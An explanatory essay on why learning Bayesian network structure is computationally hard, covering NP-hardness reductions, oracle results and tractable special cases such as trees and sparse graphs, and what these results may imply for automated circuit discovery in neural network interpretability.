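# The hardness of learning graphical model structure and what it means for automated interpretability

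## Dependency graphs, neural circuits and computational hardness

Structure learning is the task of recovering a graph of dependencies among variables from data, tests or experiments. Given hospital records of smoking habits, diagnoses and X-ray results for thousands of patients, a structure learning algorithm would be used to identify which of these variables depend on each other directly and which are related only through other variables. Biologists have used such graphs to study genes and proteins, and engineers have used them to diagnose faults. Computer scientists have proved that many versions of the task are hard, in a technical sense explained below.

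Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, face a task that seems very similar. They want to know which components of a network produce a given behaviour and how those components connect. The answer is again a graph, and they increasingly use algorithms to search for it. But unlike a doctor studying a patient, an interpretability researcher can read every weight and change any internal value, so it isn't obvious that the older hardness results apply.

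### Bayesian networks and Markov networks

A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph (arrows between variables that never lead back to where they started) and one probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) gives a small medical example. Smoking and a second cause, which we can take to be air pollution, point to lung cancer, and cancer points to two effects, a cloudy X-ray and breathlessness. The distribution for breathlessness might be a table with two entries, a probability of 0.9 with cancer and 0.05 without.

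The graph makes a claim, the Markov condition: once the parents of a variable are fixed, its non-descendants carry no further information about it. If we know that a patient has cancer, learning that she smokes does not change the odds of a cloudy X-ray. The joint distribution then splits into a product with one factor per variable,

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i).$$

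The factored form takes much less space than a full table. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 joint outcomes, and a full table needs 31 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest. In the factored form, each of the two causes needs one number, cancer needs four (one for each combination of its two parents) and each of the two effects needs two, for a total of 10.

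How many numbers we save depends on the graph. Suppose we list the same five variables with the effects first, in the order X-ray, breathlessness, cancer, smoking, pollution, and allow arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. Breathlessness then needs an arrow from X-ray, because the two are correlated. Cancer needs arrows from both, smoking needs one from cancer, and pollution needs arrows from cancer and smoking. This graph represents the same distribution, but it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 13 numbers. If we draw every arrow that an ordering allows, we need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, as many as the full table.

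That last graph can represent any distribution, so finding *a* Bayesian network for a distribution is trivial. The problem only becomes interesting when the graph must fit within a complexity budget. A budget of 10 numbers allows the graph that starts from the causes but rules out the one that starts from the effects. Budgets can also limit the number of parents per variable, which is a different restriction. A graph on five variables with at most two parents each never needs more than 15 numbers, whereas a budget of 20 numbers allows a variable to have four parents.

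A rule called d-separation lets us read further independences off the graph. Take two variables and a set S of other variables whose values we know. A variable on a path between them is a collider if both of the path's arrows next to it point into it. S blocks the path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path, the two variables are independent given S. So smoking and pollution are independent as long as we know nothing about cancer. Once we know that a patient has cancer, they become dependent. Finding out that she never smoked then makes pollution a more likely cause. A cloudy X-ray has a similar but weaker effect because it is a descendant of cancer.

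An algorithm can check such statements against data with conditional independence tests, which assess whether two variables are independent once a given set of others is fixed. Inferring the graph from the test results also requires assuming faithfulness, which means that the graph implies every independence in the distribution. Faithfulness can fail by coincidence. Kitson and colleagues construct a network in which the graph connects A and C, but the probability that both are 0 is 3/32, the product of the separate probabilities 1/4 and 3/8, and the other three combinations also match. A test on A and C would find no dependence, and an algorithm that relied on it would miss the connection.

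Even perfect tests may not identify a single graph. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences, so purely observational data cannot distinguish them. Two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, where a v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no edge between them. The cancer graph is the only member of its equivalence class, because smoking and pollution form a v-structure at cancer and reversing either of the lower arrows would create a new one. If we drop pollution, no v-structure remains, and four graphs fit equally well.

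Markov networks have undirected edges and can contain cycles. Each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours, the variables it shares an edge with. However, these graphs cannot represent some independence relations. A Markov network for the cancer example must join smoking to pollution because the two are dependent once cancer is known, but the graph then no longer shows that they are independent when cancer is unknown.

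### Neural networks as graphs

A neural network also has a graph, and its designers know it in full. The nodes of this computation graph are pieces of the computation, and the edges carry the output of one piece to the input of another. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the investigator chooses how large a piece to count as one node, which might be a single neuron or something much bigger. The nodes in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) include attention head 10 at layer 6 and the whole multi-layer perceptron of layer 5. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately.

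A node's activations are the values it outputs on a particular input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. A feature is typically a direction in the space of possible activation values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which a feature must correlate with its concept, and raising or suppressing the feature should also change the behaviour connected with that concept.

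A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers hold to produce a given behaviour. A much-studied behaviour is completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out whether some attention head matters here, one can ablate it, that is, knock out its contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Or one can run the model on a second sentence with the names changed, record the head's activation there, and insert it into the run on the first sentence. Replacing activations in this way is called activation patching; the term also covers replacement by a fixed value. The effect of patching a set of components S on input x is

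$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ stands for the inserted values and $M$ is a score such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

To test a whole circuit, researchers instead leave the circuit alone and patch everything else. The circuit is faithful if this preserves the output on the stated inputs. Some definitions also require that the behaviour break down when the circuit is removed. This sense of "faithful" is unrelated to the faithfulness of a distribution to its graph.

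The entire network is a faithful circuit for everything it does, just as the graph with every arrow represents every distribution, but neither is informative. Hadad and colleagues describe the usual convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret, which plays the same role as a complexity budget. This convention also creates the search problem, because even a graph with only 100 edges has about 10³⁰ subgraphs. In an automated search, a program chooses which components to patch, scores the results and returns a subgraph. Automated interpretability also includes using language models to write descriptions of features, but the search for circuits is the part that resembles structure learning.

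The resemblance has limits. Data flows through a computation graph in one direction, so, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the graph places its variables in a partial order. We already know that layer 3 comes before layer 4, whereas in the medical example the data did not provide a good ordering, and a bad one required three extra numbers. The nodes are also deterministic functions of their inputs, so they add no noise to average away.

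### What it means for a search to be hard

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. At n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

Complexity theorists usually begin with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether a distribution has a Bayesian network with at most 10 parameters, or whether some circuit of at most 50 neurons gives the same output as the whole neural network on a given input. The search version asks for the Bayesian network or the circuit. Solving the search version also answers the decision version. In *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets*, Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues (2025) prove that finding a Bayesian network within a parameter budget remains NP-hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

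NP is the class of decision problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Almost all researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and hardness results depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Researchers prove a new problem hard with a reduction, which efficiently translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) base some of their proofs on the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to one another. These proofs turn any such graph into a neural network that contains a circuit of the permitted size exactly when the graph contains the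 clique, so a fast algorithm for finding circuits would also solve the clique problem quickly.

Sometimes the exponential growth in running time can be confined to one quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where k is the chosen parameter and the exponent c does not depend on k. One example is vertex cover, the problem of finding k nodes that between them touch every edge of a graph. A simple algorithm solves it in time about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the factor is about a thousand, however large the graph. For clique, the exponent of n grows with k in every known algorithm, and trying every set of 10 nodes among 1,000 takes more than 10²³ attempts. Clique is W[1]-hard, the parameterized counterpart of NP-hard, so it has no fixed-parameter algorithm if a conjecture similar to P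 ≠ NP holds.

Some problems are probably harder still. We can check whether a small circuit matches the network on one given input by running it once. Checking that it matches on all inputs means searching for a counterexample, and a network with only 30 binary input variables has over a billion possible inputs. The problem is then to decide whether there exists a small circuit such that, for all inputs, its output agrees with the network's. Problems of this form, with one "exists" followed by one "for all" and a quick check at the end, make up the class Sigma-2, which contains NP and which theorists believe is strictly larger.

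These hardness results concern the worst case. An NP-hardness proof shows that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every instance (if P ≠ NP), but the instances used in the proof may be very unusual, such as a network constructed to encode a clique problem rather than trained. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, do reasonably well on many instances that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about real interpretability problems to justify extra assumptions. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. Typical-case hardness, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails even on randomly drawn instances, would be more worrying, but that claim needs separate support.

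The number of samples a learner needs is separate from the time it takes to use them. Kitson and colleagues give the number of directed acyclic graphs on five variables as 29,281; on eight variables it is about 787 billion. The data needed to pick out a good candidate from a finite list grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, which here rises from about 15 to about 40 (in base 2), while the time needed to try the candidates one by one grows with the length itself, here by a factor of about 27 million. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that a modest number of samples is enough to find a network within the budget that comes close to the true distribution, but their procedure takes time exponential in that number. Unlimited data would not help either, since the problem stays hard even for a learner with an oracle that correctly answers any question about independence. This is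 important for neural networks because anyone who has the model can generate as many samples as their computing resources allow, so a shortage of data alone would hardly be a barrier.

The search for structure inside a trained network may meet the same barriers as the search for structure in data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares existing circuit discovery methods to structure learning by independence tests, and argues that both scale badly because they must assess potential edges separately. This similarity between methods leaves open whether the underlying problems are equally hard. Learning structure from data is hard partly because the arrows can't be seen, and access to the weights ought to remove that difficulty. It is also hard because the goal is a small graph and there are exponentially many to choose from, and it is much less clear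 how seeing the whole network would help with that.

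## Why the smallest Bayesian network is hard to find

Most programs that learn Bayesian networks from data score how well a graph fits the data and search for a graph with a high score. Scoring is easier than searching. Common scores are sums with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents. The search would also be easy if we could choose each variable's parents separately. With 100 variables, each one has 4,951 possible sets of at most two parents, and a computer can check them all very quickly.

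The best parents for different variables can conflict. Suppose the best parent for A is B, the best parent for B is C, and the best parent for C is A. These arrows form a cycle, which a Bayesian network can't contain, so we must give at least one of the three variables a worse parent. With many variables and many overlapping cycles, it becomes hard to work out which variables should get worse parents.

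The feedback arc set problem is a basic version of this difficulty. The task is to decide whether deleting at most k arrows from a directed graph can remove every directed cycle. This is NP-complete even when no node touches more than three arrows, and two of the main hardness proofs for Bayesian networks use a reduction from it.

### Small samples and simple graphs

In *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, Chickering (1996) studied the problem of deciding whether any graph with at most K parents per variable reaches a given score on a given dataset. He used the BDe score, a Bayesian measure of how probable a graph is given the data and some prior beliefs. When K is 1, an efficient algorithm finds the best graph. Chickering proved that the problem is NP-complete for every larger K, and credited Höffgen with a similar result from 1993.

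The proof turns a feedback arc set problem into a learning problem. Each arrow of the original graph becomes a group of five variables. The single best way to connect each group creates a directed path along the original arrow, and any other way multiplies the score by at most 24/25. The best-scoring graph is therefore the acyclic graph that omits the fewest of these paths, and finding it solves the feedback arc set problem.

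The instances are odd, though, because the dataset is a single record in which every variable equals 1, and the difficulty comes entirely from the prior beliefs. Chickering specified these with a network containing ten hidden variables for each arrow. Nobody would expect to learn much from one record, and few people hold such beliefs. So the search might still have been easy with simpler graphs, ordinary priors, or more data.

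Dasgupta (1999), in *Learning Polytrees*, tried simpler graphs. A polytree is a directed graph that contains no cycles even if we ignore the directions of the arrows. Dasgupta measured the cost of a polytree by the uncertainty, in bits, that remains in each variable once we know its parents:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{i} H(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i).$$

A lower score means a better fit. Good choices of parents conflict here too, because a polytree on n variables has at most n − 1 arrows. Suppose a variable looks like a fair coin flip, but two others together determine it completely. Making those two its parents removes a full bit of uncertainty, but may leave another variable without a parent. Good parents can also be hard to notice. If X₁ records whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads, the three coins together determine it, but any two give no information about it.

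Dasgupta proved that for some constant c greater than 1, it is NP-hard to find a polytree with at most two parents per variable whose total conditional entropy (the sum of each variable's entropy given its parents) is within a factor c of the lowest. The proof assumes that the learner has the exact entropies, with no sampling error. A rougher approximation is easy to find. If all the variables have equal entropy, the best branching, a graph in which each variable has at most one parent, has at most twice the total conditional entropy of the best polytree, and an efficient algorithm for finding the best branching dates from the 1960s.

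The best exact algorithms for polytrees take exponential time. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2026), in *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning*, reduce the exponential factor in the running time from about 3ⁿ to just over 2ⁿ for any fixed limit on the number of parents. They also show that lowering the base clearly below 2 would refute a standard conjecture about set cover. For arbitrary scores and no limit on parents, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly good polytree unless P = NP.

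Meek (2001), in *Finding a Path is Harder than Finding a Tree*, restricted the graph even further, to a path, in which the variables form a single line. This makes sense for some applications, such as working out the order of locations along a stretch of DNA. Finding the best path is NP-hard, even though every path is a tree and the best tree is easy to find.

Meek's proof starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a walk along the edges of an undirected graph can visit every node exactly once. Each node becomes a variable with the values 0, 1 and 2. For each pair of nodes, Meek adds eight records to the dataset, in which all the other variables are 0. If the graph has an edge between the two nodes, their values agree in six of the eight records; otherwise they agree in four. Each link in a path then has one of two scores, the higher one if the graph has an edge between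 that pair of nodes. A path with only high-scoring links exists exactly when the original graph has a Hamiltonian path.

A graph with 10 nodes has 45 pairs, so it produces only 360 records. The result holds for three common scores, including a Bayesian one with a uniform prior over graphs, so it doesn't depend on a strange prior or a degenerate dataset. We can build the best tree by repeatedly adding the strongest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. This doesn't work for paths, because no variable in a path may have more than two neighbours, so a link that looks good now may block better ones later. Meek points out that good heuristics exist for this kind of problem. The best tree also scores at least as high as any path, so we can compare a heuristic's path with it to see the most that the heuristic could have missed.

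### Unlimited data and the LEARN problem

More data might still have made the problem easier. Dasgupta's result holds even with unlimited data, but the best polytree may fit the true distribution poorly, and finding the least bad fit could be harder than finding an exact one. In *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2003) dropped the restriction to polytrees and required the graph to fit exactly.

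As a dataset grows, almost all the scores that people use in practice come to agree on two points. They rank any graph that can represent the true distribution above any graph that can't, and among the graphs that can, they favour the one with fewer parameters. Statisticians call such scores consistent. With enough data, then, the best-scoring graph is the smallest one that represents the distribution exactly. Chickering and colleagues therefore replaced the dataset with the distribution itself, and called the resulting decision problem LEARN:

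> Given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, a distribution P over them and a number d, is there a directed acyclic graph that can represent P exactly with at most d parameters?

If the variable Xᵢ can take rᵢ values, the number of parameters is

$$\sum_{i}(r_i-1)\prod_{X_j\,\in\,\text{parents of }X_i} r_j ,$$

which gives 10 for the lung cancer network from the previous section.

An input that listed P in a full table would have exponentially many entries, and a dataset might need exponentially many records to guarantee the right ranking. Chickering and colleagues instead describe P with a Bayesian network that contains extra, hidden variables. Summing over the values of the hidden variables gives P, the distribution of the observed ones. An algorithm for LEARN thus starts with a complete and compact description of the process that generates the data, but the graph it looks for can contain only the observed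 variables.

### Turning cycles into parameters

LEARN is NP-hard, and the proof again starts from feedback arc set. Each node Vᵢ of the original graph becomes a variable with nine values. For each arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ, Chickering and colleagues add seven observed variables, A to G, and one hidden variable, H. In the generating network, Vᵢ points to B, B points to C, and F points to Vⱼ. H points to both C and F. (A, D, E and G play supporting roles. A points to B, D and G point to E, and E points to F.) No directed path runs from Vᵢ to Vⱼ, because C and F are connected only through their hidden common cause, H.

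C and F remain dependent whichever observed variables we fix, because only fixing H would block the path between them. A network without H therefore needs an arrow between C and F, which can point either way.

Suppose the arrow points from C to F. In the generating network, C is a collider between B and H, so once we know C, learning B tells us something about H and therefore about F. A plain chain B → C → F would wrongly imply that B and F are independent given C, so F also needs an arrow from B. If the arrow points from F to C instead, C needs an arrow from E by the same reasoning. The two options need different numbers of parameters because C has three values and F has only two.

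| Variable | Values | Parents if C → F | Parameters | Parents if F → C | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and G | 9 each | none | 24 | none | 24 |
| B | 2 | A, Vᵢ | 81 | A, Vᵢ | 81 |
| E | 2 | D, G | 81 | D, G | 81 |
| C | 3 | B | 4 | B, E, F | 16 |
| F | 2 | B, C, E | 12 | E | 2 |
| Total | | | 202 | | 204 |

Pointing the arrow from C to F means that C and F together need 16 parameters instead of 18, but it also completes a directed path Vᵢ → B → C → F → Vⱼ. If we pointed C to F for every arrow of a cycle in the original graph, the Bayesian network would contain a directed cycle, which isn't allowed. So we must use the 18-parameter option for at least one arrow in every cycle, and the smallest network uses it as few times as possible. Finding that network therefore means finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle in the original graph.

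The proof requires that there be no other way to save parameters, and the variables with nine values ensure this. To reverse any of the other arrows without changing what the network can represent, we would first need another arrow, which would add at least 16 parameters, while bridging the gap adds at most 12. The proof also has to exclude coincidental independences, which might allow a smaller graph. Chickering and colleagues therefore give each variable with two parents a probability of 1/16, 1/64 or 1/128 of being 0, depending on whether neither, one or both of its parents are non-zero. They prove that probabilities following this pattern always give a distribution faithful to the generating network. Each number also fits in ten bits, so the description of P stays short.

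For an original graph with m arrows, the question of whether deleting k of them breaks every cycle becomes the question of whether P has a network with at most

$$d=186m+18k+16(m-k)+16s+32t$$

parameters. Here s is the number of nodes with one incoming arrow and t the number with two. A node variable needs 16 parameters if it has one parent and 32 if it has two.

The simplest example is a cycle of three nodes, V₁ → V₂ → V₃ → V₁. It has three arrows, each node has one incoming arrow, and deleting one arrow is enough. The formula gives

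$$186\cdot 3+18+16\cdot 2+16\cdot 3=656.$$

The answer to LEARN is yes with a budget of 656 parameters but no with 654, because we would then need the option with fewer parameters for all three arrows, and the network would contain a directed cycle. The generating network needs only 645 parameters, but it uses three hidden variables, which LEARN does not allow. A full table for the 24 observed variables would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. Anyone can solve this instance by eye, but solving the same problem for a graph with hundreds of overlapping cycles is as hard as feedback arc set.

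In this construction, choosing the option with more parameters for every arrow prevents cycles. The three-node example then has 660 parameters, four more than the minimum. For any original graph, the resulting network is less than 1% larger than the smallest one, because each arrow adds 204 parameters, when the least it could add is 202. The proof therefore gives us no reason to think that a nearly minimal network is hard to find. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list as an open question what happens when the parameter bound has a multiplicative gap, which would allow for some excess of this kind.

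No variable in the construction needs more than three parents, so LEARN remains NP-hard even if we limit the number of parents per variable to any fixed k of three or more. Chickering and colleagues left the case of two parents open but thought it was probably NP-hard too. Chickering's 1996 proof covers two parents, but only for small samples.

### Why oracles do not help

Many learning algorithms build a graph piece by piece, using conditional independence tests or similar small questions, instead of comparing whole graphs. Because data is limited, some answers will be wrong. To find out whether correct answers would make the problem easy, theorists imagine an oracle, a device that answers every question of a certain kind correctly in one step.

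Chickering and colleagues show that LEARN remains NP-hard with any one of three oracles. An independence oracle reports whether any two variables are independent given any set of others. An inference oracle gives the probability that a small set of variables takes particular values, where "small" means no larger than some fixed number. An information oracle gives the mutual information between two variables given a small set of others, which is how much knowing one of the two then reduces uncertainty about the other. In the journal version, Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004) extend the result to any combination of these oracles.

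Suppose an efficient algorithm could solve LEARN with the help of an oracle. The input describes the distribution P by giving the network that generates it. If the oracle's answers can be computed from that network in polynomial time, this computation can replace the oracle, which gives an efficient algorithm for LEARN on its own. No such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

We still need to show that the answers are easy to compute. We can answer independence questions by applying d-separation to the generating network. This is quick, and the answers are always right because the distribution is faithful to that network.

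Probabilities take more work, since computing them in an arbitrary Bayesian network is hard, but the networks in this proof are easy to split into smaller parts. To find the joint probability of particular values for five variables, we also fix the value of the B variable that points to each C variable among the five. No path can then pass through a C variable, so the network splits into small polytrees whose probabilities we can compute directly. We repeat the calculation for every combination of values of the extra B variables and add up the results. There are at most five of these variables with two values each, so this takes at most 32 rounds. We then compute mutual information from the probabilities with a standard formula.

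LEARN is hard even when no information is missing. The solver has the exact probabilities and the whole generating network, including hidden variables, and can compute whether any two variables are independent given any others. The solver must still choose the direction of the arrow between C and F in each group. With m groups there are 2ᵐ combinations, and an independence test on one group does not show which choice is best for the whole graph.

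This result depends on the hidden variables. If the distribution were faithful to a graph over the observed variables alone, and each variable had at most some fixed number of parents, a polynomial number of independence tests would be enough to find the graph. The shape of the graph can also matter. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (Ganian and Korchemna, 2026) shows that learning is fixed-parameter tractable if deleting a few edges would remove every cycle from the undirected graph of possible links.

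### When a small network is sure to exist

LEARN includes instances where the answer is no, and these look especially difficult because we seem to need to rule out exponentially many graphs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues define a problem without such instances, called REALIZABLE-LEARN. Some Bayesian network with at most p parameters is guaranteed to represent P, and the task is to output one. A scientist with good reason to believe that a simple model exists would face this problem.

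We already know that this search is NP-hard, because an efficient program for REALIZABLE-LEARN would let us efficiently solve LEARN on the instances from the feedback arc set proof, which is NP-hard. We could run the program on any of these instances, even though the promise might be false there. If it takes longer than it ever would with a true promise, we stop it and answer no. Otherwise, we count the parameters of the network it outputs and check whether that network represents P. If the network passes both tests, a small enough network exists, and the answer to LEARN is yes. If it fails either test, the answer is no, because the program would have found a network that passes if the promise were true.

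This argument needs a quick way to check whether a given network represents P. The independence oracle provides one, although even its perfect answers don't make such a network easy to find. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that we can remove an arrow from X to Y without losing the ability to represent P if X and Y are independent given Y's other parents. So we can start with every arrow that the network's ordering of the variables allows, a graph that can represent any distribution, and try to remove the arrows that the given network lacks, one at a time. This takes at most one question per pair of variables, and we can compute each answer from the generating network.

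We also know that a modest number of samples is enough for a learner that doesn't have P itself and only has to come close to it. To make this precise, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that all the variables are binary and that some network with at most p parameters represents P. To find a network with at most p parameters within distance ε of P, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of samples roughly proportional to

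$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(p\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon}+n\log\frac{p}{n}\,\log n\right).$$

The expression in brackets is approximately the logarithm of the number of candidate networks. If we round each parameter to one of about n/ε values, there are about (n/ε)ᵖ ways to fill in the tables, which gives the first term. The second term comes from the number of possible graphs. With p parameters in total, each variable has p/n on average, enough for about log₂(p/n) parents, each chosen from about n variables.

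An earlier bound, which Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis published in 2020, depends on the largest number of parents that any variable may have. If one variable out of 100 has ten parents and the others have none, the network has only 1,123 parameters. The earlier bound is calculated as if every variable could have ten parents, which gives about 100,000 parameters, while the newer bound uses the smaller number.

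The procedure in the proof finds a good network by listing all the candidates and comparing them with the samples in a kind of tournament. For 100 variables, a budget of 1,000 parameters and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives just under a million samples, ignoring constant factors and the dependence on δ. Datasets of that size are common, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which is too many for any computer to work through.

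## Limits and assumptions that make directed structure learnable

Finding the best Bayesian network takes polynomial time if each variable has at most one parent, but it is NP-hard if variables can have two. Learning a richer graph than a tree efficiently therefore requires a further limit or assumption, and several natural ones help less than one might expect.

### Trees and treewidth

The standard method for trees is the Chow–Liu algorithm, which dates from 1968. It looks for the tree with the lowest total conditional entropy, the same cost that Dasgupta used for polytrees. Knowing a variable's parent reduces our uncertainty about the variable by the mutual information between the two, so the cost of a tree is

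$$\sum_i H(X_i)-\sum_{\text{edges }X_i - X_j} I(X_i;X_j).$$

The first sum is the same for every tree. The best tree is therefore the one whose edges have the most mutual information in total, and the algorithm finds it in four steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between every pair of variables.
2. Sort the pairs from strongest to weakest.
3. Go down the list and join each pair with an edge, unless the edge would close a loop.
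4. Choose any variable as the root and point all the edges away from it.

Suppose A is a fair coin flip, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. The mutual information is 0.53 bits for A and B, 0.28 for B and C, and 0.17 for A and C. The algorithm joins A to B and B to C, then skips A and C because joining them would close a loop. Any variable can be the root, because whichever is chosen, no variable has two parents. There are therefore no v-structures, and all the resulting graphs are Markov equivalent. With 100 variables there are only 4,950 pairs to measure.

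The algorithm finds the best tree even if the true graph is not a tree, but that tree may be misleading. In the lung cancer example, a tree that joins both smoking and pollution to cancer implies that the two causes are dependent until we know whether the person has cancer and independent afterwards, which is the opposite of the true relationship.

The next step is to allow graphs that are nearly trees. Treewidth measures how far an undirected graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and a graph that joins all n nodes to one another has treewidth n − 1. For a Bayesian network, we first join any two parents of the same child and then ignore the directions. Low treewidth is useful because all known exact methods for computing probabilities in a Bayesian network take time exponential in the treewidth. But finding the best network under a treewidth bound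 above 1 is still NP-hard, as Korhonen and Parviainen proved and *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports.

### Independence tests on sparse graphs

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses conditional independence tests instead of scores. It assumes faithfulness and that no hidden variable is a common cause of two observed ones. PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes the edges between pairs that are independent with nothing fixed. It then deletes the edges between pairs that become independent when we fix one neighbour of either variable, then two neighbours, and so on.

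In the lung cancer example, PC starts with ten edges. It first removes the edge between smoking and pollution, which are independent with nothing fixed. Fixing cancer then removes five more, such as the one between smoking and the X-ray, and leaves the four correct edges. To find the directions, PC uses what it fixed at each step. It separated smoking from pollution without fixing cancer, so cancer must be a collider, with arrows from both causes. It had to fix cancer to separate smoking from the X-ray, so cancer can't be a collider between those two, and the arrow must point from cancer to the X-ray. The same reasoning gives an arrow from cancer to breathlessness.

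PC is fast on sparse graphs because it only needs to condition on small sets of variables. If two variables have no edge between them, and the second is not an ancestor of the first, then the parents of the second separate them. So if no variable has more than k neighbours, PC never has to condition on more than k variables at once, and the number of tests grows at most as $n^{k+2}$. For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each, about 780 million of the roughly 10³³ possible tests condition on three or fewer variables, and PC usually runs far fewer than 780 million.

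This is compatible with the LEARN problem being NP-hard even with perfect independence tests and at most three parents per variable. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) explains why. In each part of the LEARN construction, two variables, C and F, have a hidden common cause, and the difficulty comes from choosing which way to point the arrow between them. Causal discovery can use a double-headed arrow, C ↔ F, to show that neither causes the other. With this option C and F need only 12 parameters, compared with 16 or 18 before, and every part of the construction gets the same answer. The solution therefore gives no information about the feedback arc set problem.

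PC can still fail when there are hidden variables, because the only sets that separate two variables may include a variable that is next to neither of them. The FCI extension handles this by searching a larger set of candidates, but that set can include almost all the variables, so the search can take exponential time. Claassen and colleagues show how to build the required sets from neighbours and from separating sets that the algorithm has already found. If no variable has more than $k$ neighbours, their method needs at most about $n^{2(k+2)}$ tests for $n$ variables. That is $10^{20}$ tests for 100 variables and $k = 3$, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The method also outputs a graph of the causal relations that hold in every model consistent with the tests, rather than a Bayesian network.

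PC does not always find the smallest possible separating sets, although Claassen and colleagues state that it does. *Revisiting Causal Discovery from a Complexity-Theoretic Perspective* (Ganian, Korchemna and Szeider, 2024) proves this by constructing graphs in which three variables are enough to separate a certain pair, but PC may find only a set whose size grows in proportion to the number of variables. The bound for sparse graphs still holds, since it depends only on the number of neighbours. But large sets are a practical problem, because a test that fixes 30 binary variables may have to check a billion combinations of their values.

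### Cliques and the number of tests

PC can be very slow if even one variable has many neighbours. Suppose there are 100 variables, and the only edges connect one of them to each of the other 99. Before PC accepts any one of these edges, it tests whether the edge's two variables are independent given each of the 2⁹⁸ subsets of the central variable's other neighbours.

Later algorithms avoid some of this work. Mokhtarian, Elahi and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Causal Discovery*, look for a variable that they can safely remove without disturbing the relations among the rest, learn its neighbours, delete it and repeat. Their number of tests is exponential only in Δ, the largest number of parents, and grows as

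$$n^2+n\Delta^2 2^{\Delta}.$$

For 100 variables with at most five parents each, this is about 90,000, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, no algorithm based on independence tests can do much better for a given Δ. However, many graphs with a large Δ are easier than the worst case. If the central variable in the example above is the common effect of 99 independent causes, it has 99 parents, but tests with nothing fixed are enough to show that the causes are independent of one another.

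*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) identifies a quantity that describes the difficulty of each graph more closely. It is defined on the essential graph, which represents all the graphs that are Markov equivalent to the true one. An edge in the essential graph is an arrow if all these graphs agree on its direction, and undirected otherwise. The quantity, s, is the size of the largest undirected clique, which is the largest set of variables in which undirected edges join every pair. With p variables, $p^{O(s)}$ conditional independence tests are enough to find the essential graph, where $O(s)$ is at most a constant times s, and at least $2^s-s-1$ tests are necessary.

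The Greedy Ancestral Search algorithm builds up a set of variables that always contains all the ancestors of its members. To extend the set, it first identifies two kinds of variable that it can't add yet. If two variables are independent until we also fix a third, the third must be a collider or a descendant of one. If a variable depends on some member of the set, but fixing variables outside the set removes this dependence, the variable must have an ancestor outside the set. The algorithm then adds the remaining variables. Those added in the same step form groups, and within each group the algorithm never needs to fix more variables than the largest clique contains, not counting the ancestors it has already found.

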